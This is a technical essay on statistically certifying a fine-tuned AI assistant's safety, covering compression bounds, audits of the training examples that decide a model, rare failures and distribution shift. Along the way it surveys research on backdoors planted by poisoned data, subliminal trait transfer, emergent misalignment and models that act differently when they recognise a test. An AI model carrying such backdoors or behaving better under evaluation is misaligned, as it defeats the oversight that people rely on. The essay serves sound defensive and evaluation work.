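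These studies make a small k plausible, because the frozen model can contain nearly everything the assistant needs. They don't show that k would be ten or one. P2L also has to count every remaining failure, and the repaired Mistral model still complied with one harmful request in six. False refusals count too, since the company's safety property requires the model to answer harmless requests. If reviewers mislabelled 1% of the 10,000 requests, a model that handled every request correctly would still be counted as failing on about 100 of them, which gives a bound of 1.4%.

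Fine-tuning can also damage abilities that the safety property doesn't measure. When Xie and colleagues trained their reasoning model on a full set of short refusals, its average safety score rose from 38% to 99.5%, but its accuracy on reasoning tests fell from 58% to 18.5%. When they had the model rewrite the responses in its own words before training, its accuracy was 49% and its safety score was 96%. The company would need to test for such losses separately, or certify a second property that covers them.

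### Why a small hand-picked set is not enough

*Safety at One Shot* trains on a single example, so k = 1, but the bound also needs the model's results on N − k other cases from the same distribution. A model trained on one example could perform terribly, and only its results on other cases can show that it doesn't.

Zhang and colleagues selected their example from 256 harmful requests. Their optimisation method compared the repaired model with the original safe model on harmful requests and with the fine-tuned model on ordinary tasks. The general compression bound would be 4.6% at 99% confidence if the 256 requests had been a random sample from some source, the other data were independent of them, and the repaired model had refused the remaining 255. But the requests came mostly from a collection that people had written to test models, so there is no natural population to which this figure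 would apply. The bound would also not cover false refusals, because all 256 requests were harmful.

The 330 test requests provide better evidence. Llama 3 complied with none of them after the repair. If they had been a random sample, the held-out bound would be 1.4%, regardless of how many examples the repair used.

The same issue arises in research on *coresets*, small subsets chosen to stand in for a whole dataset. A coreset can serve as the compression set in the general bound, as Bazinet and colleagues point out in *Bound to Disagree*, but the choice of subset still loosens the bound.

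How the company finds its examples can matter more than how many it uses. Suppose it trains its assistant on ten examples, and the model handles all the other requests correctly:

| Where the ten examples came from | Bound at 99% confidence |
|---|---|
| Specialists wrote them without seeing the 10,000 requests | 0.046% |
| P2L picked them from the 10,000 requests | 0.25% |
| Someone picked them by hand from the 10,000 requests | 0.87% |

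In the first row, all 10,000 requests are a held-out test. A model trained on examples written in advance would probably fail on some of them, but even with ten failures its bound would be 0.20%, still below P2L's. The company should therefore try this kind of training first. P2L becomes worthwhile if specialists cannot foresee which requests the model will get wrong.

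## What an audit of the decisive examples can show

If Pick-to-Learn (P2L) picks 50 of the company's 10,000 requests, those 50 and the training routine determine every parameter of the adapter. Reviewers could read all 50, check their labels, rerun the training and obtain the same model. With ordinary fine-tuning they would have to read all 10,000, because any of them may have changed the result. An audit of the 50 establishes some useful facts, but reviewers who have read everything the adapter learned from may still not know how the assistant behaves. Several experiments since 2025 have shown that examples can look harmless and still produce unwanted behaviour.

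### What reviewers can check

| Check | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| Trace each of the 50 requests to the company's logs | The examples came from real traffic |
| Read each request with its label and target answer | The labels are correct |
| Rerun the training and compare the parameters | The stated procedure produces this model |
| Confirm that the routine loads no other data | No other fine-tuning data affected the adapter |

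Reviewers don't have to read the other 9,950 requests to know what shaped the adapter. Deleting any of them would leave the selection and the model unchanged, so an error among them can't have altered the adapter.

Other text may have altered it, though. The routine may use thousands of general examples, which don't count towards k, and another frozen model writes some of the answers that the assistant imitates. Reviewers who read only the 50 requests could miss most of the text used to train the adapter. If the company certifies its assistant through a surrogate, as Bazinet and colleagues propose in *Bound to Disagree*, the decisive examples are the surrogate's, and the assistant may have learned from different data.

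Reviewers can also check the certificate. For the general bound of 3.2%, they rebuild the model from the 50 requests, run it once on the other 9,950 and confirm that it makes no errors. That bound holds however the company chose the 50. The 0.79% bound holds only if the selection is stable, so reviewers would have to rerun the whole loop, which takes about 510,000 runs of the model instead of 10,000. Neither check can show that the company fixed its training routine before it saw the data, or that it didn't try several datasets and keep the one with the smallest k. The company would have to prove this another way, for example by depositing the routine and then the data with an outside party.

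### Correct examples leave the behaviour open

In the earlier example of a model with a single cut-off, P2L picked two requests, one with a harm score of 5 and the label "answer", the other with a score of 7 and the label "refuse". Both labels were right, but a reviewer could not tell from these two examples what the model does with a request that scores 6.5. The model refuses it, because the training method puts the cut-off halfway between the two examples, at 6. A method that put the cut-off just below 7 would fit both examples equally well, but its model would answer the request.

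The decisive set isn't unique either. If the starting cut-off had been 6, P2L would have picked no requests and returned the same model, with k = 0. The two requests are enough to rebuild the model from one starting point with one training method, but they don't explain why the model treats a new request as it does.

The assistant starts from a pretrained model with billions of parameters. Reading the 50 examples does not audit that model, even though it largely determines how the assistant generalizes from them to all other inputs.

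### Traits that pass through harmless data

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can acquire a trait from data that seem unrelated to that trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with several open models. They instructed a teacher model to love cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining replies. The student often named the cat as its favourite animal, although it was never given the instruction and a reviewer who read all its training data would have found only numbers.

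The effect depends heavily on the training method. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 replies from a teacher model that favoured cats. After full fine-tuning, which can change every parameter, the student named the cat 3% of the time. With a rank-1 adapter, which can change each weight matrix in only one direction, it did so 87% of the time. They found that the effect declines steadily as rank increases, once the learning rate is tuned for each rank, and that full fine-tuning needs far more data to produce it. Nief and colleagues had concluded that the effect was an artefact of adapters and was strongest at intermediate ranks. The newer findings are a problem for certification because the very small adapters that give good PAC-Bayes bounds may be especially likely to pick up hidden traits.

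Transfer also depends on context. Nief and colleagues trained one student model on data from a teacher that favoured wolves. The student named the wolf in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, and in 13% without a system prompt. The company's construction keeps the system prompt fixed, which makes transfer more likely.

Sometimes no single example reveals anything, because the signal lies in frequencies across the whole dataset. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's replies, then built new lists by drawing every number at random with those frequencies. The new lists produced 40 to 92% of the original transfer in models with 160 million parameters, but only 5 to 36% in four larger models.

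Tang and colleagues also varied how closely the teacher and student were related. When both were the same small model, 97% of the students showed a stronger preference than any control student, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the two had different initial parameters and had seen their pretraining data in a different order, only 19% did, with a median increase of 0.8 points. The company can therefore lower the risk by taking its target answers from an unrelated model, but it can't remove it, because preferences have also passed between unrelated models through answers to ordinary questions. According to Feng and colleagues, people and language models could often spot traces of the preference in those answers, so reading the answers would have helped in those cases.

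Fifty examples are probably too few to carry a trait in this way. Feng and colleagues found that more distinct examples strengthen the transfer and that repeating a small dataset does not make up for having fewer. Tang and colleagues did get about 90% of the full effect with a few hundred texts, but their student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word, which contain more information than the words alone. The thousands of general examples seem more likely to carry the trait, if a biased model wrote them.

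Selecting genuine examples can also transmit a trait. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) started from 740,000 existing pairs of answers, each with one marked as better. They kept the 25,000 pairs that best matched an instruction to be sycophantic, and made a second selection for an instruction to be malicious. Training on either selection strengthened the corresponding trait, even in unrelated models. P2L selects examples for a different reason, and there is no evidence that its selections do this, but reviewers who approve 50 examples one at a time have not checked their combined effect.

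Hu and colleagues developed a tool that may help by searching for the system prompt that would make the training data most probable. On number lists from animal-loving teachers, it found a prompt naming the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, while seven standard search methods never did. They tested it only on datasets they had built to carry a trait, and they warn that the prompts can contain invented details. The number datasets had 10,000 examples each, so it isn't clear how well the tool would work on 50 examples.

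### Narrow data with broad effects

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws, and it began giving malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the rate of malicious answers was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked for their interesting results, and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. A competent reviewer would notice the flaws in the code but would probably expect the model to write bad code, and few reviewers would predict that it would talk of harming people.

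Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the open models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, did so in both training runs. Reducing GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of its original value removed about three quarters of the misalignment, while the model kept 98% of its performance on the coding task. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment fell in all four large model families it covers. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that a model's activations before the narrow fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. So the same examples can be almost harmless or quite damaging, depending on the starting model and the training settings, both of which are part of the rebuilding rule.

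The faults can also be harder to see than those in bad code. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) used medical, legal and security advice that James Chua and colleagues had generated with a language model. Chua and colleagues had removed the overtly harmful answers and those that safety classifiers flagged. Training on the remaining bad advice still made four open models give misaligned answers to 17 to 35% of general questions, compared with less than 0.5% after training on good advice on the same subjects. A reviewer without medical training might have approved many of the bad medical answers.

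Reading the training data is more useful when it guides testing. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. On standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, but the rate was 22% when the system prompt asked for answers formatted as Python code. In another experiment, 20% of the training data was recipes for poisonous fish dishes, and the model misbehaved only when a question mentioned fishing or the sea. An auditor who ran only the standard questions would have approved both models, but reading the training data would have shown which contexts to test.

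Measurements can then show how far a problem extends. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice in one field and measured how often they gave unsafe advice in others. After a suitable transformation, the two rates fell close to a straight line, and for medical and do-it-yourself advice the line explained 97% of the variation. For a model left out of the fit, its predictions explained a median of 67%. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes another possible warning sign, an internal "toxic persona" feature that becomes more active when as little as 5% of the fine-tuning data is incorrect.

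### Poisoned data

Attackers can plant training examples to create a *backdoor*, an unwanted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Their planted documents taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

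Reading the company's 50 requests would reveal nothing about such documents in the pretraining data. Rerunning the fine-tuning wouldn't either, because it starts from the same pretrained model and reproduces any backdoor that the adapter leaves in place. It is unclear how often an adapter would leave one in place. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic safety training, and further training on clean text gradually weakened one of them.

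The audit is more useful against poisoned fine-tuning data. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The model still refused harmful requests without the trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. In a dataset that large, reviewers who read a random sample could easily miss all the poisoned examples.

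P2L would make poisoned examples easier to find. A poisoned example is a harmful request with the label "answer", and a safe starting model refuses it. The refusal counts as a failure, so P2L is likely to pick the example. If P2L doesn't pick it, the example has no effect on the model. After a few picks, the model may have learned the trigger and answer the remaining poisoned requests, as their labels require. Reviewers might therefore see only a few poisoned examples, but even one should arouse suspicion. Finding one would also cast doubt on the certificate, because a dataset with planted requests is not a random sample of the traffic.

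### Mislabelled and unusual requests

Honest labelling errors should also turn up among the picks or the remaining failures, because a good model fails the test on a mislabelled request. This follows from the selection rule that Bazinet and colleagues describe, but there seem to be no published measurements of how many such errors P2L finds.

Suppose 100 of the 10,000 labels are wrong. The company stops the loop after 50 picks, all with correct labels, and the model handles all the remaining requests correctly. The 100 wrong labels then all count as failures. Reviewers who read the 50 picks and 100 failures would find every error, while a random sample of 150 requests would contain one or two of the errors.

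Correcting the errors takes more care. If the reviewers corrected only these labels and ran P2L again, the labels would depend on which requests the first run had picked, and the cases would no longer be independent. The company could instead have an expert check each request when P2L picks it and train the model on the expert's label. The selection remains stable if the expert judges each request on its own and would always give it the same label. The certificate then bounds how often the model disagrees with the original reviewers' labels. With 50 ordinary picks and 100 corrected ones, the bound is 2.0%.

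The rule that exposes errors also makes the decisive set unrepresentative. The set may contain no requests about poisons, because the pretrained model already refuses them all, and half of it may be in a rare dialect that the model often misunderstands. Reviewers who want to know what users ask, or how the assistant usually responds, need a random sample.

They also need one to find the oracle's mistakes. If the oracle wrongly accepts some kind of harmful answer, the model passes the test on those requests and nothing causes P2L to pick them. Only someone who reads answers that passed the test can discover the problem.

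### Attributing behaviour to examples

Reviewers may also want to know which examples led to a particular answer. *Data attribution* methods estimate this. A well-known one, the influence function, estimates how much the loss on a new case would change if training had left out example i:

change in loss ≈ (1/N) · gᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ.

Here g and gᵢ are the gradients of the loss on the new case and on example i, which list how fast the loss changes with each parameter. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss and that leaving out one example moves the parameters only slightly. For an adapter with 700,000 parameters, H has about 490 billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The result is an estimate for one case, not a bound on the risk. A compression bound limits the risk, but it counts all 50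 decisive examples equally and doesn't show which mattered for a given answer.

With only 50 examples, the company can measure their effects directly. It leaves out each example in turn, retrains on the other 49 and compares the answers, which takes 50 short training runs. This can miss joint effects. If two examples are nearly identical, leaving out either one may change nothing, even though leaving out both would change the answers.

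Tracing behaviour to the pretraining data is much harder. Vetter and colleagues identified internal features that can cause misaligned answers. Strengthening one of these features in a 27-billion-parameter model made 62% of its answers misaligned. The models' pretraining data are not public, so the researchers searched a substitute collection of a million web documents for those that activated the features most, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning models on these documents did not reliably make them misaligned, but fine-tuning them on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did. The documents were plausible sources of the behaviour, and only the training experiment showed that their content was not enough to produce it reliably.

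### Reading and the certificate

The certificate does not depend on anyone reading the decisive set, and it covers failures whose cause nobody can find. If a hidden trait makes the assistant mishandle ordinary requests, those failures are part of the risk, and the 0.79% bound applies to them with the same confidence as to any others. The certificate does not cover traits that the oracle doesn't test for, such as a love of cats, or behaviour that appears only in situations absent from the traffic.

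Reading the decisive examples helps with questions that the certificate doesn't settle, such as whether the labels express what the company intended and which contexts deserve extra tests. No formula turns the reviewers' approval into a smaller error bound, so the company can't claim a bound of 0.5% because they approved all 50 examples.

Reviewers can reject the model without weakening the guarantee. The probability that the company releases a model with a false certificate is still at most 1%, since a rejection can only prevent a release. But if the company revises its training routine in response to the reviewers' comments, it needs fresh requests for the next certificate.

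## Rare failures, changed conditions and attackers

The company's certificate of 0.79% allows 7.9 million failures in a billion requests. If the pretrained model had handled all 10,000 requests correctly and P2L had picked none, the bound would have been 0.065%, which still allows 650,000 failures in a billion. To lower that figure, the company would need more data rather than better training, because the model would already pass every case.

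### How many cases a rare failure takes

At 99% confidence, the bound for stable selections with k = 0 is about 6.5/N, and a held-out test of m cases with no failures gives a bound of about 4.6/m. To certify a risk of one in a million, the company would need about 6.5 million labelled requests for P2L or 4.6 million for a held-out test. A different calculation from the same passes and failures would not allow a shorter held-out test, because a model that fails once in a million requests on average has a 1% chance of passing 4.6 million in a row and a higher chance of passing fewer.

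*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports that some models made no mistakes in a million attempts at mathematics problems generated from one template. The upper limit on their failure rate was still 5.3 in a million, at δ = 0.005.

*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that it takes about three billion runs without a failure to show, at 95% confidence, that a program's failure rate is at most one in a billion. It suggests proving that the program is correct on most of its inputs and sampling only the rest. Suppose a simple rule answers 90% of the company's requests with fixed texts that people have checked. To keep the overall risk to one in a million, the risk on the other 10% must then be at most one in 100,000, and about 460,000 test cases from that 10% without a failure are enough to show this. Such proofs are much harder to get for a language model's free text.

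More detailed certificates also need more data. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) study systems that act only when a prediction looks reliable. They certify each tool or user group separately. Suppose such a system errs in 5% of the cases it acts on, and its operator wants to certify an error rate of at most 10%. To have an 80% chance of certifying that limit at 95% confidence, the operator needs 179 cases. Certifying fifty groups together takes 450 cases per group. If the true error rate is 9% instead of 5%, certifying the fifty groups takes 13,407 cases per group, so narrowing the margin between the true error rate and the limit increases the data needed far more than certifying many groups does.

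### Failures that matter more than others

A needless refusal and a usable poison recipe each count as one failure in the risk, so two assistants with the same risk can do very different amounts of harm. The company could instead certify an average harm score, with 1 for the poison recipe and 0.001 for the refusal. The bound on that score still couldn't be lower than 0.46%, because a clean test of 1,000 cases cannot rule out poison recipes in 0.46% of answers.

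Certifying severe failures as a separate property is clearer, and the company can then decide how much data to use for it. Some failures are unacceptable even once. If the risk is one in a million per request and requests are independent, the probability of at least one failure in a million requests is 63%.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for estimating such rare failures from small samples. The method measures the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to each test request, even when the answers it gave were harmless. It then fits a line to the ten highest probabilities, on a transformed scale, and extends the line to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of requests. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 requests for dangerous chemical or biological instructions to make predictions for sets of 10,000 to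 90,000. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) estimates how often a rare failure occurs by first making it more common. The researchers calculate how fine-tuning changed the probability of each next token, then reverse that change and continue in the same direction past the original model. Their main example is a model fine-tuned to write a safe comparison of two secret codes. It typically makes no mistake in 2,000 attempts, but one amplified version failed in 124 of 1,024. The researchers use the token probabilities in those failures to estimate how quickly the failure rate falls as the amplification decreases, then extrapolate back to the fine-tuned model. In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor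 of three of a direct count. The method estimated rates as low as about one in 100,000 using roughly 1,000 labelled answers.

The company could use these estimates to anticipate a problem that its own test is too small to detect. The estimates assume that a trend continues where nobody has measured it, so they are not certificates.

### When the requests change

A certificate applies to new cases from the same distribution as the data. If the distribution changes, a simple correction uses the *total variation distance* t, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to any event. "The model fails" is one such event, so

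new risk ≤ old risk + t.

Suppose a new group of users sends 5% of the requests and the other 95% are distributed as before. Then t is at most 5%, and the company's bound rises from 0.79% to about 5.8%. The higher bound covers the case where the model fails on every request from the new group.

The company rarely knows t. Nearly every long request is unique, so two samples of requests hardly overlap whether their sources are identical or completely different. A classifier that tries to tell new requests from old ones can show that t is large. If it marks 30% of the new requests as "new" and only 10% of the old ones, t is at least about 20%. If it finds no difference, t may still be large, because a better classifier might find one. A large t can also be harmless. For example, if every user starts to mention a new year, t may be close to 100% even though the model fails no more often than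 before.

The company can get a tighter bound when it knows what changed. Suppose the share of harmful requests triples from 5% to 15%, while the mix of requests within the harmful and harmless groups stays the same. No request has become more than three times as likely, so the risk is at most three times the old bound, or 2.4%. The correction with t = 10% would give 10.8%.

Neither correction helps if the company rewrites the system prompt, because the same requests then go to a system that may respond differently. If the change is small, the company can use new unlabelled requests to bound how often the two versions disagree, as it would with a surrogate. A larger change requires a new certificate.

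A separate guardrail likewise needs a new certificate when the company updates the assistant it monitors. If the guardrail's adapter stays fixed, recertifying takes one pass over a labelled sample from the new distribution, according to Lamb and colleagues. The pass takes little compute, but people have to label the new answers.

Frequent updates also raise the chance of issuing a false certificate. If the company issues a certificate every week with δ = 0.01, the probability that at least one of the year's 52 certificates is false could be as high as 52%. To keep that probability at or below 1% for the whole year, the company has to divide δ by 52, which raises the bound for a clean test of 1,000 cases from 0.46% to 0.85%.

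### Agents that alter what they meet next

An agent's actions, such as editing files or sending messages, affect the situations it faces later. Records of an old agent therefore don't represent the situations a new one will face. If the new agent deletes files more readily, it will find files missing more often, and the old records contain few examples of that.

The company can restore independence by counting each whole task as one case, even if it contains thousands of actions, and starting each task in a fresh copy of the environment. If the company instead certifies single actions, which seems to take less testing, a risk of 0.1% per action allows a failure in up to 10% of tasks with 100 actions. That 10% limit holds only if the company measured the 0.1% in situations that the new agent itself brings about.

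*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes separate checks of an agent's plan, its surroundings and its physical movements. If each check fails in at most 1% of tasks, the whole system fails in at most 3%, even if the failures are related. But the paper leaves open how to estimate such rates from dependent records and what to do when conditions drift. It also cites a benchmark on which 16 agents scored 68.4% for the safety of their content and only 30.4% for the safety of their behaviour. Certifying what a model writes may therefore give little assurance about what it does as an agent.

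### Attackers who search for failures

At a risk of 0.79%, someone who sends random requests from the company's traffic finds a failure after about 127 attempts on average. An attacker who learns from each refusal may need far fewer. Sending the same request repeatedly can also work, because the model's output is partly random. If a request gets a harmful answer 1% of the time, sending it 300 times produces at least one harmful answer with a probability of 95%.

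Lamb and colleagues point out that independence does not restrict what the cases contain, so the data can include attacks, and their Egida benchmark consists of them. A certificate from such data covers further attacks from the same source, but not a different attack devised by someone who has studied the finished system.

The company could instead define the safety property to cover an attacker's changes to a request. Let U(x) be the set of allowed changes to a request x, such as rewordings that keep its meaning, including x itself. The model passes on x only if it responds correctly to every version in U(x). Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, call the probability of failing this test the *robust risk*. Each request still either passes or fails, so the bounds apply unchanged. P2L can rank requests by the version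 of each that the model handles worst.

The hard part is checking every version of a request. Suppose an attacker can replace up to three words in a 20-word request, and each word has five synonyms. The request then has 147,351 versions, so a held-out test of 1,000 such requests would need about 147 million runs of the model. If the attacker can reword the request freely, there is no complete list of versions to check.

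A search program can look for failures among the versions, but a pass means only that the program found none. If it finds none for 1,000 new requests, the company can certify that this program, with the same amount of computation, would find a failure for at most 0.46% of requests. A better program might find failures for many more.

### Compression when every allowed change counts

Learning to pass the stricter test can be hard even when checking is possible. Montasser and colleagues show this with classes of rules in which each rule fails on a few secret versions of some requests, and no two rules fail on the same version. These classes have VC dimension at most 1, so ordinary learning is easy. But a learner that finds a rule passing the stricter test on the training requests learns little about which other requests that rule is vulnerable on. Montasser and colleagues prove that for some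 of these classes, no learner that must return a single rule from the class can reliably reach a low robust risk, however much data it has.

A majority vote can succeed where single rules fail. If no two rules fail on the same version, a vote of any three is always right, because at most one of them is wrong about each version. Montasser and colleagues use sample compression to prove that voting works for every class of finite VC dimension d. They train each voter on a small group of retained examples and all the allowed changes to them. The total number of retained examples is on the order of d times the dual VC dimension, which can be exponential in d.

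In *Sample Compression Scheme Reductions*, Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami (2024) study how much robustness adds to the size of an existing compression scheme. They apply the scheme to a dataset containing every allowed version of every example. If the scheme keeps an altered version, a message has to specify which one. With 147,351 versions, this takes about 17 bits per retained example. For the company's 50 requests, these extra bits would raise the general bound from 3.2% to 8.8%.

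A stable scheme doesn't need this message. The rebuilding rule can generate all versions of the retained originals and rerun the selection, and stability ensures that it picks the same versions as before. The bound would stay at 0.79% if 50 requests were still enough, though the stricter test would probably require more. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) describes a stable scheme called CycleRobust, which resembles the perceptron. Examples that its current rule already handles under every allowed change don't affect the result.

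Some robust learning problems have no small compression scheme. Attias and colleagues construct a class in which every input has a twin, and an attacker can swap the two. This class can be learned robustly, but unlike learnable classes in ordinary yes-or-no learning, it has no fixed number of retained examples that is enough for datasets of every size.

The best current result on robust learning does not use compression. In *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, Montasser (2026) trains rules on random resamples of the data, requires each rule to withstand all the allowed changes, and takes a majority vote. He analyses what happens when one example is left out and proves that the amount of data needed grows only in proportion to d, whereas the compression argument required an extra factor of the dual VC dimension.

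The number of training runs also depends on that factor. Montasser proves that for some classes, any learner that relies on such training runs needs at least as many runs as the dual VC dimension, even with unlimited data. The theorem also doesn't specify its constants, so a company that used this method would still have to test the finished vote on held-out requests to get a number.

### A judge that misses failures

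A certificate bounds the rate of failures according to the judge that decides whether each case passes. Let r be the true risk, s the share of real failures that the judge catches and f the share of good answers that it wrongly flags. Then

judged failure rate = s · r + f · (1 − r).

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) uses the same relation for the share of correct answers. Since false alarms can only add to the judged rate, the true risk is at most the certified bound divided by s. For the company's 0.79%:

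| Share of failures that the judge misses | True risk at most |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.79% |
| 10% | 0.88% |
| 20% | 0.99% |
| 50% | 1.6% |
| 90% | 7.9% |

False alarms create a different problem, because when failures are rare, a small error in the assumed false alarm rate can greatly change the estimated risk. If the judge flags 3% of answers and catches 90% of real failures, the true risk is about 1.1% when it wrongly flags 2% of good answers, and about 2.2% when it wrongly flags 1%.

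The company has to measure the judge's errors against human labels. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a test that estimates both error rates on a human-labelled sample and adjusts the certification threshold to match. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) makes a related correction, with intervals that account for the limited size of both the test and the human-labelled sample. Suppose people collect 100 real failures and the judge catches 90. With 99% confidence, it misses at most 19% of failures from that source, so the company's bound becomes 0.98%, with 98% confidence overall.

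People would have to read more than 10,000 answers to find 100 real failures if fewer than 1% of answers failed. Researchers can plant failures instead. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) inserts faults into correct records of clinical tasks and measures separately how often judges miss the most harmful ones. But natural failures may be harder for judges to spot than planted ones.

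P2L makes the problem worse because it trains against the judge. Suppose the starting model gives 1,000 harmful answers to the 10,000 requests and the judge catches 900 of them. If training removes only those 900, the judge misses all 100 that remain. The true risk is then about 1%, above the 0.88% in the table for a judge that misses 10% of failures. The company therefore needs people to check answers from the final model. If they read 1,000 answers to new requests and find no failures, the held-out bound is 0.46%, which does not depend on the automatic judge.

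### Models that recognise a test

Suppose a model mishandles 5% of real requests but none that it recognises as tests. The company tests it on 1,000 requests, finds no failures and calculates a bound of 0.46%. The bound holds for requests that look like tests, but real requests come from a different distribution. If some cue always separates the two, such as an unusual format or a missing user history, t is 100% and the test gives no guarantee about real use.

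Models appear to detect such cues. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in each of six models, a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the model's internal activations. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that, across 37 open models, the ability depends more on instruction tuning (training to follow instructions) than on size.

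It is less clear how much this changes their behaviour. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that the bias could go in either direction, since a model might also misbehave in a test because it realises its actions have no consequences. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly about being tested, and more when researchers removed that reasoning. By contrast, *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models showed a gap in compliance of more than 1%. Even a 1% gap, however, would be larger than the company's whole bound.

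More realistic tests reduce the problem. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared several signs of test recognition in GPT-5.2. These signs were roughly 100 to 1,000 times as common in traditional alignment tests as in real traffic, but in simulated deployments they were within a factor of 2.6 of the real rate. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes a similar comparison by counting how often the model says it is being tested. Its developers caution that a model can recognise a test without saying so.

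The company can remove the cues by releasing the model to a small random group of users and having people judge a random sample of its answers afterwards. These answers come from real use, so the model has no test to recognise, and the held-out bound applies as long as the traffic stays the same. The bound would not cover a model that starts to misbehave on some date after the sampled requests were made.
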